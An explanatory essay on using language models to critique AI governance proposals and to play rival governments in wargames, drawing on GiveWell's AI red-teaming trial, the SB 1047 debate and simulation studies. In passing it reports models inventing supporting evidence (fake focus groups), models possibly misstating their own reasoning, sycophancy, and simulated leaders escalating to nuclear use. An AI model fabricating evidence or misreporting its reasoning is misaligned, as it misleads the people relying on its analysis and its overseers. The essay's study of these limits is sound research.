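# Language models as critics and simulated adversaries of AI governance and strategy proposals

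## What model critics and simulated adversaries are

A model critic is a language model asked to find faults in a plan, bill, treaty or strategy. A simulated adversary is a language model that plays a rival government, firm or leader and responds to the plan as that rival might. Both are recent additions to red teaming, a practice in which people attack a plan so that its authors can fix it before it takes effect.

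The plans in question are AI governance proposals. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for any proposal that seeks the benefits of AI and reduces its risks by governing how people develop or deploy it. Examples include a company's internal safety policy, a state law or a treaty.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It contains a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers begin with pre-training, in which they feed the model an enormous quantity of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. A language model's task in pre-training is to predict what comes next in a document, given its opening.

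A language model needs more than grammar to predict text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what each of them believes and wants. On this account, pre-training leaves a model able to simulate many characters, and a simulated adversary relies on that ability. A persona prompt, which is an instruction to answer as a given kind of person or institution, selects one character. But the character is based on the training text, which for a foreign ministry will mostly contain what the ministry published and what outsiders wrote about it, and very little of what its officials say in private.

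Developers then refine the model through post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the others. Marks and colleagues think of post-training as refining one particular character, a helpful "Assistant", although they are unsure how complete this account is. A model's answer to a policy question therefore depends both on which words are likely to come next and on which answers people liked. A list of objections may be fluent and well organised because people rewarded those qualities, even if the objections are wrong. The same training may also encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever is asking even when that makes the answer less accurate.

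A language model will often give different answers to the same question. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Setting a control called temperature to zero makes the software always pick the most probable token, but the answers still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines sent one model 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 answers began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

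The answers differ because computers round their numbers, which makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions. A server changes that order according to how many requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the texts then diverge. When the company's engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

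One run of a model is one sample. If a model raises a given objection with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An objection with a 20% chance of appearing in one run has about an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten. More runs won't produce an objection that the model never raises, and they will repeat any mistake that it makes reliably.

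### One draft, three uses

The following agreement is invented, and no government has proposed it. States A and B promise each other four things:

- Neither will allow a training run that uses more than a fixed amount of computation.
- Each will declare its large data centres.
- Each will admit the other's inspectors to declared centres on 30 days' notice.
- Either may leave the agreement on 90 days' notice.

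The short draft deals with a problem that researchers take seriously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how states could check one another's compliance. Its threat model includes states that spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating the checks. Inspectors might respond by counting chips on site, or by re-running a piece of work to confirm that the chips did what their owner reported.

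The authors of the A–B draft could give it to a model critic, which returns a list of objections. One of them might read as follows (this output and the two after it are invented as well):

> Inspectors may enter only the centres that a state has declared, so a state that wants to exceed the cap will do so at an undeclared site.

*What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how the charity evaluator GiveWell used models in this way on its own research. Staff had ChatGPT compile a 15-to-20-page overview of the academic literature on a topic. They then gave a model this overview, their published report and internal materials, and told it to generate 20 to 30 possible critiques without filtering them, then check whether each was already in the report. *DOCKET* (2026), a test built on US federal rulemaking, uses a much shorter instruction that asks models how a proposed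 rule should change.

A simulated adversary gets a role, a goal and a situation, and it returns a decision. Told to play B and to build the strongest model it can without an open breach, it might produce this:

> B trains its model in four stages. Each stage stays just under the cap and starts from the previous stage's saved weights. B reports four separate runs and says it has complied.

A person or another model then decides what follows, and A responds. This makes the exercise a wargame, and developers now write dedicated software for wargames. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), for instance, leading models play against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Models can also play roles other than states. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey, describes LegalSim, a system that searches for harmful strategies that a legal procedure permits.

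In a simulated population the model plays many parties at once, each with its own circumstances, and all of them live under the rule. Suppose that B passes the duty to declare on to its companies. The output is then a pattern of behaviour:

> Of 40 firms, 26 declare their data centres. Nine split their equipment among buildings just below the size that must be declared. Five wait to see whether inspectors visit other firms.

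*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) simulates a small society of this sort, made up of AI developers, regulators and users. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) applies the method to AI adoption. Law in Silico, another system in the legal survey, adds institutions by simulating lawmaking, court rulings and enforcement.

These outputs need different checks. Anyone can test the objection about undeclared sites by reading the agreement. B's four-stage run contains two claims. The first is that the text permits the manoeuvre, which a lawyer and an engineer could settle between them. The second is that B's government would really do this, which can only be tested with evidence about how governments behave. The drafters may well want to close the gap even if they doubt that B would use it. The count of 26 firms out of 40 is useful only if simulated firms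 decide as real ones do, and in roughly the right proportions. A model that forecasts behaviour badly can therefore still be good at finding loopholes, but a population simulated with it would be useless.

### What a good objection must do

Models produce objections cheaply, so the author's problem is to decide which ones deserve attention. A good objection has four marks. It is true, it hits something the plan depends on, it is new to the authors, and it is specific enough to act on. (Some studies have experts score objections against a written rubric.)

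An objection can easily fail any one of these tests. "The agreement has no exit clause" is false, since either state may leave on 90 days' notice. "The draft does not name the language in which inspectors will write their reports" is true but unimportant, because the agreement would work without that detail. "B might cheat" is true and important, but the authors already know it, which is why they included inspections. "Verification will be difficult" gives them nothing specific to change. The objection about undeclared sites does better on every test, provided the authors had missed it. It points to the inspection clause and suggests a repair, such as a right to visit a suspected site.

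Narayanan and colleagues recommend finding what a plan depends on by listing its assumptions, the conditions that must hold for it to work. They did this for five US proposals on advanced AI and found that four depended on a third-party auditing industry with the capacity and access to audit AI systems. An objection that there are not yet enough such auditors would, if true, damage all four. The A–B agreement similarly depends on each state being able to find out where the other keeps its chips.

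Novelty is an awkward criterion for judging objections because the same objection may be new to one drafting team and familiar to another. Truth is also awkward when an objection is about the future, as most objections to a treaty are. Before the event, the most anyone can show is that the text allows the bad outcome and that somebody would have a motive to bring it about.

### How people red-team a bill

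Red teaming began in the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that it started as an exercise in critical thinking and that in AI it has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models. Red teaming a draft law brings back some of the practice's original breadth.

The best-documented case is a California bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. According to Narayanan and colleagues, it would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. The bill covered "critical harm", which included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. As the bill neared its final votes, Neil Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, attacked it in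 *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (2024). He chose an official, gave that official a motive, and asked what the text would let such a person do.

In one of Chilson's scenarios, set in 2030, a security company ships a faulty update that stops millions of computers from starting, at a cost of $400 million. A small subcontractor's tool, which relied in part on a large AI model, had failed to catch the error. The ambitious prosecutor pursues the model's developer because it is rich and famous. The damage is below the bill's $500 million threshold, but the bill also covered other grave harms of "comparable severity", and the prosecutor argues that $400 million is comparable. The accident itself then serves as evidence that the developer did not take reasonable care.

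In another scenario, an official who wants to stop AI development altogether uses the bill's requirement that developers send their safety protocols to the state. The official opens an investigation into whether a protocol complies, demands more information, and asks a court to halt development until the investigation ends. Chilson also suggested roles without working them out, including a company that uses the law to slow a competitor and an auditor who wants to keep a client happy. Any of these roles would work as a persona prompt for a simulated adversary.

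The prosecutor scenario meets most of the criteria for a good objection. It cites a specific clause, and the clause matters because the $500 million threshold was supposed to limit the bill's reach. It is harder to say whether the objection is correct. The wording permits the argument, but a court might have rejected it, and no court will decide because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The scenario also comes from Chilson, who had opposed the bill from the start.

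Criticism did change the bill before the veto. Chilson lists provisions that were removed from earlier versions, including criminal penalties, fees on developers, and a new state agency that could set pre-release requirements. He adds that many of these changes addressed concerns the bill's supporters had dismissed as fanciful. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz traces many of the last amendments to the AI company Anthropic, which had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it.

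The bill still failed. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) describes how it exposed divisions within the AI community. Newsom's stated concerns, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), included fragmented regulation and the need for federal coordination. Those are objections to having any state law of this kind, so a red team could not have resolved them by closing every loophole in the text. California later passed a less comprehensive law, SB 53.

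### How few tests bear on AI governance directly

Very few studies test models on real AI governance plans and then check the results. The broadest, *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), collected 1,233 AI policy instruments and asked models to predict whether a measure would pass, whom it would affect, and whether it would help or harm them. It scored predictions of passage by balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on adopted measures and accuracy on failed ones, so guessing scores about 0.5. A model given the text of the bill scored 0.80, below the 0.86 of a simple rule that used only the jurisdiction. Adding dated events from before the decision raised the model's score to 0.89.

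The same study also tested simulated actors. When one model considered all the affected parties together, it scored 0.77 out of 1 on predicting whether a policy would help or harm each of them. When a separate instance played each party in isolation, the score fell to 0.65, and three rounds of messages between the instances raised it only to 0.70. These results measure forecasting and do not show whether a model can raise a good objection.

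*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) starts from short stories about harms from AI, such as political manipulation, and has a model rewrite each story as if certain policies were in force. A model adjusted to match the ratings of ordinary people then scores how severe and how widespread the harm seems in the new version. The process is automated because there are so many combinations of policies to assess. Political manipulation alone had 31 possible measures, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. The paper states that the scores measure perceived harm, not actual harm. A policy that makes a story more reassuring will therefore be rated as reducing harm whether or not it would work.

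Research on simulated AI races is related, but it doesn't test any particular plan. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), models play companies that can develop AI slowly and safely or take risks to move faster. The researchers checked how well the models understood the game before interpreting their choices, and found that a model could recall the rules well but track the state of play poorly. A legal move by a simulated B is therefore weak evidence that the model has understood B's position.

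Simulated populations have a similar gap. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review, found that researchers still do too little to validate their simulations. Le and colleagues cite a count in which 15 of 35 such studies relied on plausibility alone for validation.

Most of the evidence on critics and adversaries therefore comes from US rulemaking, charity evaluation, philosophy, nuclear crisis games and economic games. How well it applies to AI governance depends on the task. Finding a gap in a federal rule is probably much like finding one in the A–B agreement, but reviewing a charity involves nothing close to predicting a rival government's next move.

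## The case for testing plans with language models

Careful criticism takes a lot of expert time. In late 2023, GiveWell assigned about five researchers to look for flaws in its case for each of its four top charities. According to GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024), they spent two weeks full-time on each charity, or about 50 working days between them. Five to seven colleagues who knew the programmes better helped them, and one to four outside experts commented on each charity. In GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, staff estimate that this work led to about $37 million of grants in 2024 that they would not otherwise have made, and stopped about $20 million that they would have made, out of some $340 million.

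GiveWell lacks the capacity to do this for everything it funds. Its smaller grant areas don't justify a long human review, and GiveWell argues a model might give them extra scrutiny at low cost. A legislator's office or a small think tank with a draft like the A–B agreement is in a similar position, and a model may be the only critic available to it, even if a mediocre one.

Wargames are harder still to arrange. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from a Washington think tank, puts the cost of a typical analytical game for the US government at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. The best players are overbooked, and a think tank that can barely get an American general for a day has little hope of getting a Chinese or Russian national with government connections. Those are the people whom the authors of the A–B agreement would most want at the table.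 The essay proposes that models play the missing roles, so that analysts could run several games for the price of one. (One of its three authors was head of federal delivery at the company Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the idea.)

Developers of wargaming software also promise speed. *Generative Wargaming*, Johns Hopkins APL's page about its own system, promises games in days instead of months. According to Military Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025), human games are too cumbersome to replay, but players in an AI game can go back a turn if an expert rules their move unrealistic. People who work on AI strategy have the same complaint about their own methods. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) calls scenario planning "expensive and slow" and proposes a tool that would run hundreds of simulated futures from a written description and let the user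 ask what would have happened under a different plan.

### GiveWell's model critic

Supporters also point to the breadth of models' knowledge. A large model's training text covers far more fields than any drafting team has read, and a model with a search tool can read through a new literature in minutes. GiveWell tried to use that breadth between May and September 2025.

In the first attempt, staff gave a model a published report and asked for critiques. Many of the replies repeated concerns that the report already discussed, made academic points with no bearing on cost-effectiveness, or exaggerated speculative problems. After trial and error, and advice from people with more experience of AI tools, staff settled on the longer procedure described earlier, in which one model surveys the literature and another drafts 20 to 30 objections and checks whether each is new.

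The second model's prompt lists categories to cover, including evidence quality and implementation problems, and includes the question of why someone from the target community would say the programme won't work. After the novelty check, the model estimates how much each objection would change the programme's cost-effectiveness, keeps the best 15 and gives a confidence level for each. Researchers who know the programme then read the list, discard most of it and question the model about the rest.

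Generating ideas first and filtering them later was meant to produce less obvious ones. GiveWell says in a forum post about the trial that it doesn't know which parts of the prompt help and which do harm. The novelty check reduced repeats but didn't eliminate them, and the model didn't help pick out its best objections. Asking for many citations in the first answer made the critiques worse, so researchers asked for sources later in the same conversation.

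One of the better objections was that floods wash soil into drinking water, which makes chlorine less effective, and that none of the trials behind GiveWell's mortality estimate for chlorination took place in a year of severe flooding. GiveWell had not considered this and planned to look into it, but had not confirmed the claim about the trials. Another objection was that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less keen to build piped water systems. Staff thought this plausible, but the model had supported it with invented focus groups in Kenya and Malawi. The models also gave figures without a sound basis, such as a 15–25% fall in cost-effectiveness, and criticised data that GiveWell doesn't use.

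The table gives the results for the six areas.

| Grant area | Objections generated | Worth pursuing | Of those, new to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | three separate runs | 3 | 0 |
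| Bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

GiveWell discarded about 85% of the objections. Of the 17 it kept, staff had already thought of 11. Those 11 were not in the documents given to the model or, according to the forum post, in GiveWell's public writing on the topics, so the model was not just repeating GiveWell's own words. Some of them, about how to monitor the seasonal malaria programme, matched concerns that a human red team had taken several weeks to identify. A less experienced team might have found all 17 new.

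Each area took about 75 minutes of staff time, with 15 minutes spent gathering documents and running the prompts and about an hour reading the output. If a run takes *T* minutes and returns *N* objections, and a share *p* of them is worth pursuing, each useful objection takes *T*/(*Np*) minutes. With 15 objections and a 15% success rate, a run yields 2.25 useful objections at about 33 minutes each, including 27 minutes of reading. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that about 30% of critiques were relevant. At that rate, a run yields 4.5 useful objections at about 17 minutes each, including 13 minutes of reading.

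These are low prices, but they rise if the author counts only what is new. Six areas at 75 minutes each come to 450 minutes, and they produced six objections that GiveWell had not considered, so each cost about 75 minutes. (The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the seasonal malaria work involved three runs.)

The figures also exclude the time needed to check whether an objection is correct, which could be days, and the serious problems that the models missed. The 30% is a rough guess, since GiveWell had not repeated the test with the same prompts and documents.

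The largest omission is a comparison with human researchers. A commenter on the forum post asked whether researchers would have learned as much by spending the same time on the literature, and the author replied that GiveWell had not rigorously compared the two. A skilled researcher might well come up with two good objections in 75 minutes of reading. GiveWell could test this by giving some researchers the model's list and others only the literature, then having a third group score the objections without knowing their source.

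GiveWell staff thought the model helped most on topics with a substantial literature that they had not yet absorbed. For syphilis, it found studies that were new to the researchers, although their own later review found others it had missed. Staff thought it added little on bed nets, which GiveWell had studied thoroughly, or on malaria vaccines, about which less had been published. The counts in the table support this view only weakly, since syphilis and bed nets each produced three objections worth pursuing, with two new ones for syphilis and one for bed nets.

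If the pattern holds, a model critic should be most useful on the parts of an AI governance plan that have precedents in other fields. Inspections, exit clauses and third-party audits all have long histories in arms control or finance that an AI specialist may not know. A model should be less useful on questions with few precedents, such as how to count a training run that a state splits into stages.

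It is uncertain how much better the results would be today. The three models in the trial (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro, which staff liked best) are more than a year old. The forum post predicted that a first AI pass would be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026. Yet in a podcast recorded in August 2026, GiveWell reported "more limited success" with AI critiques of its research than with an AI tool that catches errors in its cost-effectiveness models. Spreadsheet errors are usually easy to confirm once someone points them out, while an objection to a research judgement may still need investigation. The AI critiques have not yet matched the human red team's effect on grants.

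### Changing one thing at a time

Some arguments for models apply better to simulated adversaries than to critics. When people play a wargame twice, the second game differs from the first in many ways. The players may be new or may remember the first game, and the adjudicator may be in a different mood. With models, an analyst can hold everything fixed except one feature of the plan. For example, the analyst could run the A–B agreement 200 times with 30 days' notice of inspections and 200 times with seven days' notice, then compare how often B cheats.

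*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) applies this method to a simple game about war. In each round, two agents each choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. An agent does best by attacking while the other holds back. Mutual restraint is second best, mutual attack is third, and holding back while the other attacks is worst. The agents don't know how many rounds there will be.

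Chupilkin ran this version 20 times with each of four models, and 65% of the 80 games ended in war. He then made one change at a time, with another 80 games for each. Adding a third agent raised the share to 81.3%. Letting the two agents send each other public messages lowered it to 42.5%. Telling them that the game would last exactly ten rounds led to war every time. Games in every version stopped after ten rounds, so this last test changed only what the agents knew. Historical crises don't allow such a clean comparison, because the number of rivals, their deadlines and their means of communication all vary together.

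Experiments with language models can also leave much more detailed records than human wargames do. In this one, the software stored each agent's action, message and private reasoning on every turn, and other researchers can rerun the prompts and code. CSIS cites a 2023 finding by the US Government Accountability Office that there are barriers to obtaining wargame data. However, a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its choice, and League and Dawson (2026) warn in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that models can report their reasoning falsely.

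League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, nevertheless make a strong case for scale. They say that AI play allows "hundreds of iterations in hours rather than dozens over months". In their game, two nuclear-armed states have a border dispute. Earlier studies, including *AI Arms and Influence*, had led them to expect escalation, but the models avoided war, even after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers then gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they offer this as a hypothesis about where escalation comes from. It is still relevant to the simulated B that split its training run into four stages, because that B had been told to build the strongest model it could. That simulation would need to be rerun with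 other goals before anyone could blame the treaty.

Running more games reduces sampling error but not bias in the model. If a simulated B cheats in a share *p* of games, the standard error of an estimate from *n* independent games is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a share of 65%, that is about 5 percentage points with 80 games and under 2 with 800. But if the model is simply more aggressive than a real government, 800 games will give a precise but wrong estimate of how often that government would cheat. League and Dawson compare this bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which reweighing cannot reveal.

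A supporter can reply that the comparison between versions of a game matters more than the result of any one version, and that a biased model can still be used for this if its bias stays the same when the rules change. If a model is 20 points too warlike in every version, subtracting one version's result from another's removes the bias. Chupilkin's ten-round game gives some reason to doubt that the bias does stay the same. The agents there explained their choices by backward induction, the textbook argument that restraint earns nothing in the last round, so it earns nothing in the round before, and so on back to the start. The models may have attacked because they knew the theory. Chupilkin says that the results don't directly generalise to states, and recommends the method for testing theoretical intuitions and generating hypotheses.

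### How a language-model wargame runs

An agent in Chupilkin's game has only two possible moves, while a rival government has any number. The loophole that worries a treaty's drafters is usually one they would not have listed as an option. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) built Snow Globe, a system for games in which players may do anything they could do in real life. They worked at IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, and they released the software for anyone to use.

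A game begins with a scenario, which the designer can write or have a model expand from a short prompt. Each player then gets a profile, a few sentences that serve as its persona prompt. For example, a "data scientist" is more likely than a "lawyer" to raise concerns about training data. Players can also form teams, where each member gives its own answer and a leader combines them.

On each turn the software sends each player its profile, the history of the game so far and a question: "What action or actions do you take in response?" The player answers in ordinary prose. After all the players have answered, a moderator called the control decides what happens. It is instructed to weave the plans into a coherent story of the next month, or whatever period the game uses. Hogan and Brennen found that adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to produce events that no player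 had ordered, such as riots or defections.

The control's account goes into the history, which is the players' only memory. A designer who wants B to hide something from A gives each player its own incomplete history. After the game, the analyst can ask the control specific questions about the record ("Was a lawyer consulted at any point?") or ask for the main lesson.

A person can take over any of these jobs. The software shows a human player the same text it would have sent to a model and puts the typed reply into the game. People drafting a treaty could therefore play A themselves against a simulated B, with a human expert as adjudicator. NATO defence attachés played against an AI-powered adversary this way in November 2025, in an imagined Arctic crisis, according to the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026). Snow Globe can also run on a gaming laptop with a small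 model, so people can use it without sending a confidential draft to an outside company.

Hogan and Brennen demonstrated the system on HAIWIRE, an existing exercise in which a group draws a random AI incident and then a series of further developments, and says how it would respond to each. A single model played the whole group, as the management of a technology company whose chess-playing robot had broken a seven-year-old opponent's finger during a tournament. The model proposed an apology and help with medical costs, an investigation of the robot's design and programming, a recall if the investigation found a fault, staff training, and regular updates to the family and the public. In the next development, employees were furious because most of them had learned of the accident online or from outsiders. The model then proposed open staff forums, press releases and a role for employees in analysing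 incidents.

A full game took under a minute, while a small group of people might need twenty minutes or more. The answers would make a decent checklist, but they include few hard decisions. They leave out whether an immediate apology would expose the company to a lawsuit, and what to tell employees before the investigation has finished. A human group has to argue about such questions, and participants get much of the value of a tabletop exercise from that argument.

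The other demonstration used the full procedure, with two rival leaders and an adjudicator. Two invented countries, both with nuclear weapons, dispute a province that has just declared independence. Hogan and Brennen made each leader either a "dove", told to avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk", told to pursue the national goal even if that meant war. They ran each pairing 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in one game between two doves, in four games between a dove and a hawk, and in 14 between two hawks. The gap between one and four could easily be chance, but 14 is clearly higher. The result shows that the profiles change how the simulated leaders behave, which an earlier study of a menu-based game had given reason to doubt. It provides little evidence about real leaders, since the hawks' instructions already mentioned starting a war, and Hogan and Brennen caution against relying on the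 raw probabilities.

Adjudication is the weakest part of the system. Hogan and Brennen report that the control sometimes repeats itself from one move to the next or invents plans that no player made. Forethought worries about a subtler failure, a consistent bias in the adjudicator that distorts every later turn. If the control tends to assume that inspectors find what they look for, the A–B agreement will seem to work in game after game.

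Forethought still thinks that such a tool could be useful without strong validation, because scenario planning has always aimed more at broadening people's thinking than at prediction. Snow Globe's later use offers a little support. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in April 2025 in which six people each worked with an AI assistant on an invented geopolitical crisis. They could choose among six characters, including a "Pacifist", an "Aggressor" and a "Strategist". Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Probably only four people answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number, and nobody assessed whether the suggestions were good.

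The same team found that a small model often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when its profile called for something else, while larger models usually kept to their roles better. This drift matters more when a model plays an adversary than when it works as an assistant. Anyone who used the small model to play a ruthless B would often have tested the treaty against a B that negotiated instead.

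## The case against relying on model critics and adversaries

Developers may well fix a fault like the small model's drift towards negotiation. Sceptics also make four arguments about limits they expect to remain after such fixes. Each could be right even if the others are wrong, and each leads to a prediction that researchers can check.

### Published text and published opinion

One argument is that language models are trained mostly on what people chose to publish, which is a skewed sample of what people know and think. Sceptics therefore expect a model critic to repeat familiar objections and miss those that officials raise only in private. They also expect a simulated adversary to favour the behaviour most discussed in writing about that adversary.

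Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Reddie, a wargaming expert at Berkeley, apply this to nuclear strategy in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). The field's classic authors, such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, wrote about threats and resolve. Far less has been written on how to end a nuclear war or tolerate a defeat. Governments add to the skew by publicly exaggerating their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only if an adversary believes the threat. In private, officials probe the limits of those threats. A model trained only on the public material would play a more warlike leader than the real one. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation and admit that nobody knows how models weigh these influences.

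Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, whose team ran wargames with older models such as GPT-4, complained that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", a US general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. According to The Decoder, her team also suspects that the training text contributes to this, since authors rarely cover peaceful outcomes in detail. The article gives the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example, which is odd because few crises have had more books written about them.

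The skew could be in the opposite direction in AI governance. A government that wants a treaty will publish its reasons and keep its doubts private, so a model playing that government might comply more readily than its officials would.

Models often answer questions even when their training text contains nothing useful. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, wrote questions about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives, because people rarely write about them online. The model in their experiments got almost every question wrong. Three stronger models often answered the easier questions correctly, but all of them failed the hardest. A foreign ministry's private red lines would also be missing from the training text, and a model simulating the minister would probably make up plausible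 ones.

League and Dawson doubt that training text explains the escalation, since their own models avoided nuclear war until one side received an explicit goal. They did see signs of models reciting training text in a set of Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game.

GiveWell's trial also counts against a strict version of the argument, because its models produced worthwhile objections that staff had thought of but never published. The argument is strongest for unpublished facts and much weaker for objections that a careful reader could derive from the draft itself, such as the one about undeclared data centres.

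### Nothing at stake

A real government's choices depend on its interests, its secret information, and what its leaders fear will happen to them. A persona prompt can only describe these things, and only as far as its author knows them. If this is a serious handicap, simulated actors should differ from one another less than real ones do, or only in ways that the prompt spells out. *AI Arms and Influence* cites an early result of this kind, from a simulated US–China crisis in which models failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents.

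*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) examines the hope that models can act as "Surrogates" for human participants in research. Enthusiasts praise simulated participants because they never tire and need fewer incentives than people. Needing fewer incentives may be convenient in a survey, but it is a defect in a test of a treaty, because a treaty works largely by changing incentives.

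Messeri and Crockett also warn of an "illusion of objectivity", in which researchers believe that a model can represent every point of view when it reflects those of its developers and training text. League and Dawson cite related research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found that models gave more regime-friendly answers when prompted in the language of a country with tight press control. Waight's team did not study strategic decisions, but prompting a simulated government in Mandarin rather than English could conceivably affect its moves.

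League and Dawson reply that analysts should judge models against human players, not against perfection. An American who plays B's president in a tabletop exercise doesn't know B's secrets either, and won't lose office if the game goes badly. Games also push human players towards action more strongly than real crises do. Panda and Reddie value what players bring from their careers, including institutional knowledge and attitudes to risk. The case for human players therefore depends on who is available, because a retired official from B would bring a good deal of this but an American graduate student would bring very little.

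A government could include some secret information in the prompt. League and Dawson want access to classified material for their research and would run models on local machines to protect it, which would prevent them from using the newest models. This approach is little help to a think tank without access to classified material.

### Wargames as a way to study people

Panda and Reddie's main argument is about what wargames are for. They think two groups of commentators on *AI Arms and Influence*, in which leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, misunderstand the method. One group concluded that AI in military systems would cause escalation, and the other that models could make wargaming cheap and automatic.

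No two states have ever fought each other with nuclear weapons, so researchers have no such wars to study. Instead, they run games that put people in an invented crisis and watch what they decide. The players' reasons, their disagreements within a team and the intelligence they chose to ignore matter as well as their decisions, and players explain much of this in a debrief afterwards. If models replace the players, the game produces evidence about models instead of human judgement.

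Panda and Reddie call replacing human players with models a "category error". They describe a wargame as "a method for studying human cognition under strategic conditions", and argue that the substitution treats it as a search for the best move. If they are right, the results of games between models should depend on which model is used and how it was trained, and may change when a developer releases an update, even though nothing has changed in any government.

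The objection applies fully when drafters want to predict whether B's leaders would use a loophole, such as the four-stage training run, but it is weaker when they only want to find loopholes, because that is a search for possible moves.

Panda and Reddie would use models only to assist human games. Before a game, a model could write the scenario, prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask, and look for contradictions. During play, it could help a team think through an adversary's likely responses or help the adjudicator judge an unusual move. Afterwards, it could search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns, including moments when players' stated reasons did not match their decisions. War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, describes seminars that have already used models to speed up adjudication.

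They add that none of these jobs requires a model to simulate human strategic judgement, which is hard to accept for the job of listing an adversary's likely responses. A model that does this is doing a small part of a simulated adversary's job, and any skew in its training text will affect the list. The important safeguard is that a person decides what to do with the list.

League and Dawson agree with most of this, including the point that games between models reveal more about models than about how people would fight, but they disagree about what a wargame may study. They argue that future decisions will plausibly come from people working with AI, so they would replace "human cognition" in the definition with "decision-maker cognition". An analyst who left out the AI adviser would then be modelling only part of the team. They also think a state would gain an advantage by knowing which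 models its adversaries use and what advice those models tend to give.

This is a good reason to study models, but it doesn't make a simulated B a reliable guide to B. The analyst would need to know which model B's officials consult, how they consult it and how often they follow its advice. Finding out how often they follow it requires human players with AI advisers, an arrangement Panda and Reddie also accept. The reply may be stronger for AI companies than for governments, since a company that builds models seems especially likely to use them in its own planning.

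League and Dawson also recognise that the models need calibrating, and propose comparing them with mathematically optimal play, historical cases and human players. None of these comparisons establishes how leaders would behave in a nuclear war, and historical cases are an awkward test because a model may simply repeat what happened.

### False assurance

Suppose a model raises 20 objections to the draft A–B agreement, about notice periods, definitions and the inspectors' reports. Nearly all are true, but none mentions undeclared sites. The drafters fix the problems it raised and tell their minister that the agreement has survived a red team.

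Some sceptics predict that criticism from models will make authors more confident than the resulting improvements justify, and that authors may skip a human review they would otherwise have held. These sceptics assume that models miss important flaws and that readers take a long, fluent list of criticisms as a sign of thoroughness.

Research on automatic peer review supports the first assumption. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) damaged the reasoning in AI papers and left the rest intact. In one example, the original paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy, and the damaged version added a claim of a 7% gain that no experiment supported. Automatic reviewers were not significantly more critical of the damaged versions than of the originals, nor did their reviews focus significantly more on soundness.

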